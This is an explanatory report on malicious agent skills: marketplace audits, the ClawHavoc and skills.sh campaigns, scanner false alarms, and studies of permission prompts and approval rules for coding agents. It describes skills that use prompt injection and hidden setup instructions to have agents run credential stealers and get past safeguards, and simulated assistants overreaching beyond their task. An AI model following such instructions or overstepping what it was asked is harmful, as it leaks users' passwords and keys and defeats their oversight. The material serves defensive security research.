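Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 listings from the marketplaces skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular skills and those that nobody installs. A model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill would let an agent do. An agent in a sandbox then used all but three of the skills.

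About 70% of the listings had at least one capability the team classed as elevated. Half could run commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could reach passwords or keys. Useful software needs most of these capabilities, and `invoice-sheet` has the first four. Combinations are more informative than single capabilities. The team found 397 listings with access to both credentials and the network, which is enough to leak a password. It suggests having marketplaces read such listings by hand.

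The model also checked each listing for signs of malicious intent and rated 338 (5.4%) suspicious or malicious. Roughly a third of the listings with any such sign were tools for attacking computer systems, which a security tester might want. Of the 1,621 listings that could do the most damage, 1,306 (about four in five) were rated benign, so a marketplace that warned users only about suspected malice would not warn them about these.

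Reviewers read 140 of the listings rated benign in full and found no missed threats. The miss rate could still be as high as about 2.1%, or about 125 threats among the 5,971 listings rated benign. The team has not reported how many of its 338 adverse ratings were correct. Repeat scans of 89 listings gave the same rating only 84% of the time. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built the scanner.

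### About a quarter have a weakness, broadly defined

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two sites in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose code had disappeared, which left 31,132. Software searched these for suspicious patterns and picked out 12,847 candidates, which a language model then assessed. They counted 8,126 skills with at least one vulnerability, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

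About half of those skills had only low-severity problems, such as a library with no version number or a request for more access than the skill needed. Of the full set, 8.1% had medium-severity problems, which could be careless or deliberate, and 5.2% had high-severity patterns, such as disguised code or the collection of passwords. Skills with scripts had a vulnerability more often (40.6%) than skills with only instructions (24.2%).

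To check the detector, two security researchers labelled 200 skills that were not used to build it. The detector found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. Half of those false alarms were legitimate security tools, which have to access sensitive files.

For MCP servers, the same paper cites early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%.

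The security company Snyk audited 3,984 skills in February 2026, nearly all from ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues report in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* that 534 (13.4%) had a critical issue, meaning prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download, and that 1,467 (36.8%) had an issue of "another severity level". It is unclear whether the two groups overlap, so the share with any issue is between 37% and 50%.

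Some of the less severe issues Snyk reports are simply capabilities. Its scanners flag any skill that reads outside content such as web pages (17.7% of ClawHub skills) and any skill with direct access to money (8.7%). Snyk describes these as exposure to risk and says they don't indicate bad intent. If an interface showed "security issue found" for a skill that reads web pages, it would reflect the scan accurately but wouldn't help the user much.

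### Far fewer are confirmed as malicious

Snyk's team also checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, about 1.9% of all skills scanned. All 76 had set off the scanners for malicious code and suspicious downloads. This is weak evidence of how many malicious skills the scanners miss, because the team found the 76 by scanning.

*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to confirm which published skills are malicious. The team collected 98,380 skills from two sites in January 2026 and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two researchers reviewed the 762 cases that showed suspicious activity and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. The sites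 removed 147 of these within 30 days of the team's report.

This figure is a minimum because the team did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run stopped after 60 seconds. In a sample of 413 candidates that the sandbox had not confirmed, reviewers found that 1.9% were attacks it had missed. The same rate across all 4,130 such candidates would add about 78 malicious skills and raise the total to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that runs only under a condition that never occurred during the test. The paper does not class these skills as malicious, but the sandbox could not show what that code would have done.

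One publisher produced 54.1% of the confirmed skills from a single template that imitated well-known brands. Without that publisher, the total would be 72.

In 115 of the 157 malicious skills, reviewers found behaviour that a user could not have inferred from the public documentation. 84.2% of the individual problems were in SKILL.md files, so a user who checked only the scripts would have missed most of them.

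VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found a much higher rate in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which counts 6,637 malicious skills among 35,878 submissions (18.5%). Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code and relied on written instructions. Only 90 of the malicious skills (1.4%) hid the instruction from someone viewing the file, although VirusTotal calls this a lower bound. In most cases, a person who opened the files could have seen the harmful text, though they might not have recognised it as harmful.

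### Why the estimates range so widely

| Source | What the count includes | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Malicious, confirmed by running the skill and by two reviewers | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | High-severity pattern | 31,132 | 1,619 (5.2%) |
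| Pandey and colleagues | Rated suspicious or malicious by a model | 6,309 | 338 (5.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Critical issue | 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) |
| VirusTotal | Rated malicious | 35,878 | 6,637 (18.5%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Any vulnerability | 31,132 | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Issue of another severity level | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | At least one elevated capability | 6,309 | 4,431 (70.2%) |

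The share of skills counted as unsafe can vary by a factor of several hundred depending on the definition of "unsafe" alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues found a vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills and a high-severity pattern in 5.2%. They then reviewed the 87 riskiest by hand and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23, or 0.07% of the full set. There may be more among the skills they didn't review by hand, but 26% is far above the share they confirmed to be dangerous.

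The figures also depend on which skills each study examined. VirusTotal's figure covers the skills it received, which are not a random sample of what users install. Snyk examined ClawHub during an attack on it, while Liu, Chen and colleagues took skills from two sites that index public code from thousands of sources. None of these samples includes skills that companies share internally.

#### How false alarms inflate a small number

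A detector that works well for a common problem can be badly misleading for a rare one. The share of skills it flags depends on the true share *p*, the proportion of real cases it catches (its sensitivity) and the proportion of sound skills it correctly passes (its specificity):

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Liu, Wang and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2% in their check on 200 skills. The table applies those rates to 10,000 hypothetical skills, once for a problem that affects 26% of them and once for a problem that affects 0.16%.

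| | Common problem (26%) | Rare problem (0.16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that have it | 2,600 | 16 |
| Real cases flagged | 2,145 | 13 |
| False alarms | 429 | 579 |
| Share of all skills flagged | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 2% |

The estimate is close to the truth for the common problem, because false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out, but it is about 37 times too high for the rare problem, which only one flagged skill in 45 has. The calculation uses rates the team measured for vulnerabilities in general, and a detector built only for malicious skills might raise fewer false alarms. But Liu, Chen and colleagues had a similar result in practice when they flagged 4,287 skills by pattern and could confirm 3.7% of them as malicious.

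In that case, if a marketplace showed a warning on every flagged skill, most of the warnings would be about skills that nobody has shown to be malicious, so users would have some reason to ignore them.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, a personal agent formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. In late January 2026, attackers began filling it with skills that looked legitimate, many posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. The skills' setup instructions required the user or the agent to download and run a program that stole passwords, login keys and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

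Reports of the attack give different totals, partly because they cover different dates. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* dates that audit to 1 February and says that Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* lists skills by publication date, with 28 published between 27 and 29 January and 386 more between 31 January and 2 February. All of them used the same server. OpenSourceMalware's count runs a day past Koi's audit, at a time when authors were publishing hundreds of skills a day.

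By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the marketplace had grown even faster. Bitdefender, whose figure Unit 42 cites, classed about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks as malicious.

Snyk's count of 76 is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because its data came from the same marketplace as Koi's first audit, at almost the same time. Snyk counted only skills that a person had confirmed, and it merged different versions of the same skill, which may explain part of the gap.

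### The skills.sh campaign

The second campaign used skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how someone copied the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a lookalike name. On 5 July 2026, when skills.sh first recorded installations, the skill files were still exact copies. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The skills ranked eighth on the site's trending list that day.

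The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and the harmful text was in a separate setup document. An agent opened that document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Because of this progressive disclosure, anyone who read only the main file did not see the harmful text.

Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, and the sites removed them the next day. By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations of these skills combined. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put that number in its headline beside the word "victims", although the article explains that installations were not unique users.

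The number of people harmed could be far lower than 1.7 million. The counter includes repeat installations by the same person, and the total adds together the counts for several skills that refer to one another. If everyone who installed one had installed all six that were trending on 11 July, 1.7 million would represent about 283,000 installations of the set, and Zenity Labs did see several individual counters near 300,000. Some people installed the skills before 11 July. Others may never have asked their agent to set up Paperclip, so it may not have opened the harmful document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that download counts can also be inflated. Zenity Labs says it does not know how many victims there were.

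Installation counts are nonetheless one of the few things a marketplace shows users deciding whether to trust a skill. In February, Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh and took this as a sign that curation and popularity filtering worked. Five months later, a skill that stole credentials was on the trending list. Pandey and colleagues found that the share of threatening skills on ClawHub fell from 4.6% to 2.0% as popularity rose, but they found no trend on skillsmp. Recent updates are no better as a guide, since Liu, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in vulnerability between skills updated in the past 90 days and older ones.

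### Does the agent carry out the harmful instructions?

A malicious skill causes harm only when an agent acts on it, so the share of skills that are malicious doesn't measure how often using a skill ends in harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a demonstration by Schmotz and others in which instruction files alone got past Claude Code's safeguards. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran 25 of the skills their detector flagged with the highest confidence, and 72% behaved in ways an attacker could exploit.

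Pandey and colleagues saw much less unsafe behavior when they ran about 6,300 skills, mostly once each. Three runs produced an attempt to send data out that they classed as theft, although their model had rated 206 of the listings malicious. The agent may have declined some harmful instructions and never reached others in a single session, and some ratings may have been wrong. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the result may not hold for the larger models that many people use.

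Of the 76 malicious skills that Snyk confirmed, 91% combined harmful code with prompt injection, which can lead an agent to accept code it might otherwise reject. Attackers therefore appear to expect some resistance from agents.

### What marketplace scanning catches

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal. According to Penligent, a security company, ClawHub can automatically approve skills found benign, mark suspicious ones and block malicious ones. It rescans active skills daily and shows the results on each skill's page. However, Pandey and colleagues found no mention of a mandatory review before publication in ClawHub's documentation, so users can't assume that someone has checked a new listing.

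Daily scanning can catch malicious changes that a single scan would miss. In the skills.sh campaign, a scan on 5 July would have found clean skill files, because the attacker changed them six days later. The skills stayed up for three weeks. When the same attacker published two related packages on PyPI, the main public source of Python libraries, outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

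Scanners often disagree about the same skill. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, presents a dataset of 67,453 skill versions for studying disagreements between three scanners. Pandey and colleagues also found disagreement between two methods of their own. Reading the files flagged 303 listings as threats and running them flagged 44, but only 11 listings were in both sets.

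Even a clear verdict can be hard for a user to interpret. The skills.sh page *malware-analysis-dragonflyTomb-avast* (2026) shows a "Fail" from Snyk, with a critical risk level, partly because the skill's instructions link to a suspicious download. The skill's name suggests that it analyses malware, which might be why the link is there. A user can't tell from the "Fail" alone whether the link is a threat or part of the analysis.

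Researchers have also shown that harmful skills can get past most existing scanners. This is one reason to run a skill in isolation before listing it, since its actions may reveal harm that isn't visible in its text. In August, Zenity (2026) launched a free service of this kind and said it had found dozens of malicious skills in public marketplaces.

The most detailed results come from SkillDetonate, a system built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It has an agent use a skill in a sandbox and watches for actions such as reading a password file and sending the contents elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, it caught 97% of the attacks that the researchers had planted in skills and falsely flagged about 2% of harmless skills. It caught 87% of real malicious skills.

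If those rates held for the 98,380 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues collected, SkillDetonate would catch about 137 of the 157 known malicious ones and raise about 1,960 false alarms. Only about one flagged skill in 15 would be malicious, so people would still have to review the results. Each test takes about two and a half minutes, so testing the whole collection on one machine would take about 171 days. A marketplace could run many tests at once, and would need to test each version only when it appeared.

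SkillDetonate's main limitation is that it detects only what the agent does during the test. If the agent skips the harmful instruction, the skill passes. This was the most common reason it missed real malicious skills. A user's agent, working on a different request, might follow the same instruction.

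## Does asking the user before each action catch dangerous ones?

Scanners miss some harmful skills, and an agent can overreach even without a harmful skill. A permission prompt gives the user a last chance to stop a dangerous action, but users approve nearly all prompts. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, testers refused only 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown. People have done much better in tests with fewer prompts or more obvious risks, but these tests differ in too many ways to show why.

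### What researchers already knew from phones and browsers

In the early 2010s, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported two studies of whether this worked. The first was an internet survey of 308 Android users. In the second, researchers watched 25 people install apps on their own phones. The participants did not know that the researchers studied security.

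The two studies found similar rates of attention to permissions. In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked, 10 knew about the list but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suggest they had grown tired of the warnings, which appeared for about 90% of apps.

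Few people understood the permission list. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed. A correct answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. In the laboratory, the researchers asked participants whether an app they already used could send text messages. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Some saw that an app could use the internet and assumed it could also send texts. To rule that out, they needed to know that Android had a separate permission for texts.

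Still, five of the 25 participants knew about the permissions and understood them fairly well. Felt and colleagues thought such people might protect others by writing reviews, which most participants read.

People pay less attention to something as it repeats. This is called habituation, or approval fatigue when it happens with permission prompts. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways people answer a yes-or-no question: they read it and weigh the answer, or they respond to a quick cue such as the look of the window. Repetition makes the quick response more likely. Earlier researchers had observed this with Windows prompts, Android's permission lists and browser security warnings, and had found that the effect carries over to other warnings that look similar. The paper's slides cite a 2010 study by Motiee in which 95% of participants consented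 to fake Windows prompts.

This is a problem for agents because a host often uses the same approval window for harmless and destructive commands, so approving harmless ones all day trains users to approve destructive ones too.

Felt and colleagues proposed prompting users only when the consequences could be severe. A phone would grant a permission automatically if the user could easily undo the action or if abuse would only be annoying. If the user started the action or could adjust it, the permission would be built into a control they already needed. For example, choosing two photo albums would give the app access to only those albums. The phone would prompt the user only when neither approach fitted, and would ask at installation only if an app had to act later without the user present.

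They sorted 83 phone permissions this way. The phone could grant 55% automatically and handle 23% through ordinary controls, while 16% needed a prompt and 6% needed approval at installation. Across 20 popular iPhone apps, the average app would have shown 0.25 prompts. The team didn't test whether people paid more attention to the remaining prompts.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

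A coding agent asks for permission far more often than a phone app does, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern routine commands but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

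That may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prompts a user sees are for dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%, which is higher than that of Claude Code's users. The table compares that reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused (of 10) | Harmless commands refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
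|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches every danger and also refuses 20 harmless commands | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Misses every danger and refuses 30 harmless commands | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The two reviewers in the middle have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous command and the other stops none.

People can have reasons to refuse a command even when it is harmless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

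The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, a researcher has to know which ones are dangerous, and the simplest way to know is to plant one.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

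The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only the testers, by only the reviewer, and by neither.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
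| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. If each tester had also reviewed the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, they would have stopped the six in the top row, raising the total stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

The number of testers was large enough to keep sampling error small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7% for the human figure. In the example of 1,000 prompts, a user who caught dangers at the testers' rate would stop only one or two of the 10 dangerous commands.

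Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but it doesn't explain why testers approved about 83% of the commands even early in a session. Some may have brought the habit of approving from other work, and others may not have understood what they were reading. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the commands was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start.

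### Would people be more careful with their own files?

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in an environment built for the study and a bad command could not have harmed them. Someone whose own photographs were at risk might read each command more closely. But someone working on their own project may have a deadline and, after months of use, a habit of clicking "approve", so it isn't clear which way the setting biased the result.

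Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about their usual work, and the answers suggest that higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the others to approve actions without close review (61% against 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

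Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

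The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and approving a familiar command without close review can be reasonable. It doesn't show how many dangerous commands respondents approved, but it makes it harder to dismiss the testers' result on the grounds that they had nothing to lose.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

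A bigger weakness of the tester study is that it gives no false-alarm rate for either side. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100% despite being useless. Anthropic had reported in March that the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its employees' work, but there is no matching figure for the testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the post announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default.

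Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that the automated reviewer is better than asking people constantly, but he points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of a separate claim about prompt injection in the same post.

#### Dangers that the command doesn't show

Anthropic judged the planted commands to be clearly dangerous, but many real dangerous commands would be harder to recognize. For example, the altered version of `invoice-sheet` produces the same command as the unaltered one, so even a careful user would approve it. Users may catch fewer than 13.6% of dangers of this kind.

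*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. The two groups overlap slightly. Because all the reports involve damage, they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

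The two problems can make each other worse. A user who can't tell from a prompt whether a command is safe has less reason to read the next prompt.

### Do other tests find the same?

Two independent tests ask a similar question with different designs, and people did much better in both.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a game in which players decided whether to approve an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players of such a game probably expect threats, which people at work mostly don't. The game's author also concedes that several prompts were ambiguous. One concerned a settings file in which some developers keep passwords for online services and others don't, so the same command could be harmless on one computer and leak a password on another. The author considers this a flaw in asking developers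 to make security decisions without the full picture.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people who don't work in the software industry. In one part of the experiment, 34 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping, and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. The assistant's task required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each approval prompt described the action in plain language and included any data, recipient or amount involved.

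In Yan's experiment, participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The tester study lacks a false-alarm rate. Yan's figures imply that participants approved about 73% of all prompts. They averaged 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

The figure for overreach depends heavily on one action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach because the task hadn't asked for it. Many may have thought the call was a good idea. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the overreach. They were most cautious about a public post saying the user was travelling, which 79% refused.

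These results don't show that plain language raises the catch rate from 14% to 60%, because the two studies differ in other ways. Seven of Yan's 18 prompts were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many ordinary ones. Yan's session also ended after 18 prompts, before much fatigue could build up. Approving the purchase of an airport lounge pass is also a different kind of mistake from approving a destructive command.

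The testers' result is probably the better guide for someone using a coding agent all day, because real dangers are rare and the prompts are technical. Yan's result may be closer to what a household assistant could achieve if it rarely asked for approval and described each action clearly.

### What prompts still do well

Some decisions need information that only the user has, such as which Anna an email is meant for. A prompt that shows the recipient lets the user correct the agent before it sends the email. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted this kind of check. When asked where an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

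By approving a prompt, a user also authorises the action the agent proposed and takes responsibility for it, but they can do so only for what the prompt showed. This responsibility matters most when an action affects other people or can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Prompts probably work better when they are rare. The fall from 17% to 5% among the testers supports this, and so does the finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. This evidence is indirect, because plans and commands differ in more than frequency, and none of these studies varied the number of prompts people saw before the same dangerous command.

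Under the 2012 guidelines from Felt and colleagues, `invoice-sheet` would need few prompts. The host could let the agent read the skill's own files without asking. The user would give the script access to the March folder by choosing it in an ordinary file window. Creating a new spreadsheet is easy to undo, so it would need only a notice. The host would ask before the script first contacted the exchange-rate website, and after that there would be no prompts in a normal month.

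If the author then released the altered version, the user would see a single prompt naming an unfamiliar website that was about to receive their invoices. To show it, the host would have to detect the connection and hold it until the user answered.

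## Can users settle permissions in advance with rules?

If the user refuses to let `invoice-sheet` contact the second website, the host can remember the answer and refuse every month without asking again. Users can usually set such standing rules to "allow", "ask" or "never". This could let them make one careful decision instead of many hurried ones. But in an experiment with people who don't work in software, most participants set their rules to "ask", and they let through more overreach than people who approved every action separately.

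Claude Code has all three kinds of rule and calls the last one "deny". According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Users can write rules themselves or create one by choosing "don't ask again" at a permission prompt. For file edits, that choice lasted until the end of the session, according to Anthropic's documentation from September 2025. For a shell command (a text command that the computer runs directly), it lasted permanently within the same project folder.

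### An experiment with four plain-language rules

Yan's experiment had 113 participants in three groups, who all supervised a simulated assistant through the same day, including seven cases of overreach. The 34 people in one group approved or refused each of the assistant's 18 actions, while the other two groups received fewer prompts.

For 44 participants, a model had reviewed the 18 actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant, including every one that overreached. Unlike Claude Code's automated reviewer, it couldn't block any actions.

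The remaining 35 participants first set one rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
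| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan found that rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking for approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let the assistant complete most of the actions the task required.

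Yan recruited some members of the rules group later, without random assignment. Without them, the group had only 16 people, but the result was similar. Rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action did.

Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the 13 seconds they saved could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use because people set the rules only once. Judging by the reported times, setting the rules took about 31 seconds. On a second day like the first, participants who kept their rules and decided at the same speed would spend about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for people who approved everything.

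### "Ask" postpones the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The table shows what happened to the overreach under each kind of rule.

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
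| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Only 15 ran because someone had set a rule that was too permissive.

People had good reason to choose "ask" because the categories were broad. "Send or publish" covered both a reply to a dinner invitation, which the user had requested, and a public post about the trip, which they hadn't. An "allow" or "never" rule would have applied to both. Before setting the rules, participants had answered questions about two examples from each category. They gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and in 53 of those they chose "ask" as the rule.

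But breadth doesn't explain every choice. Every action that accessed private information was overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. They then received 46 requests to read bank transactions or private messages and approved 32. "Never" would have blocked all 46 without blocking anything the task needed, but participants couldn't know that when they set the rule.

People with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people asked about every action and 46.1% under automated review. The reason is unclear. Part of the gap could arise because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But the rules group also blocked less overreach, even counting everything that "never" stopped. The popular call to the airport doesn't explain the gap either, because without it the approval rates were 61% with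 rules and 32% among people asked about every action.

Choosing "ask" may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. Participants who had earlier answered "never" to a similar example approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts they were shown, so some did change their minds. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so they may not have noticed that their rules gave them weaker protection.

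The experiment used a single simulated day with nothing at stake. Yan cautions that it compares three complete designs. The rules group differed from the others in when people made decisions and how much each decision covered, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Narrower categories might also have led more people to choose "allow" or "never".

### Which tools does a rule cover?

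A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the host knows which tools delete things. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server and applies the user's rules when the agent calls a tool. It uses a language model to sort tools by consequence, based on each tool's name, description and argument schema. The experiment with participants didn't use this program, because Yan had assigned the experiment's 18 actions to categories by hand.

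To test the program, three people labelled 120 tools, and Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model chose exactly the same set of actions as the labellers for 69.0% of tools and agreed on the main action for 90.0%. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, so agreement might be higher on an ordinary collection. On all 120 tools, the model matched the labellers exactly for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a search for words such as "delete".

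Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4% of the tools they shouldn't have. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Asking didn't help when the model was confident but wrong.

The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools. When it classified ten of them ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs. It gave each of ten clear tools the same labels every time.

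The model relies on text from the tool's author, and Yan didn't test descriptions written to mislead it. The model also classifies each tool only once, without looking at the arguments of each call. The command tool that runs `invoice-sheet` can run any command, so one label can't distinguish making a spreadsheet from deleting a folder. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be the only security boundary.

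### Developers write broad "allow" rules

Many developers settle permissions in advance, but mostly by giving the agent wide access. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter (a program such as Python that runs code) with any arguments. These two figures seem to be shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule has a broad one. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, about half of those users have broad ones.

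Other users skip the rules. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

Developers may choose "allow" where Yan's participants chose "ask" because they see many more prompts.

#### Why allowing Python allows nearly everything

Suppose the user of `invoice-sheet` is tired of approving a command like `python scripts/build_sheet.py March` every month. They could write a rule for that exact command, for the script with any folder, or for Python with any arguments. The last rule is `Bash(python:*)` in Claude Code, where Bash is the tool that runs shell commands.

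| The user allows | April's invoices | The altered script, run on March | A Python command that deletes the Documents folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python scripts/build_sheet.py March` | Asks | Runs | Asks |
| `python scripts/build_sheet.py` with any folder | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| `python` with any arguments | Runs | Runs | Runs |

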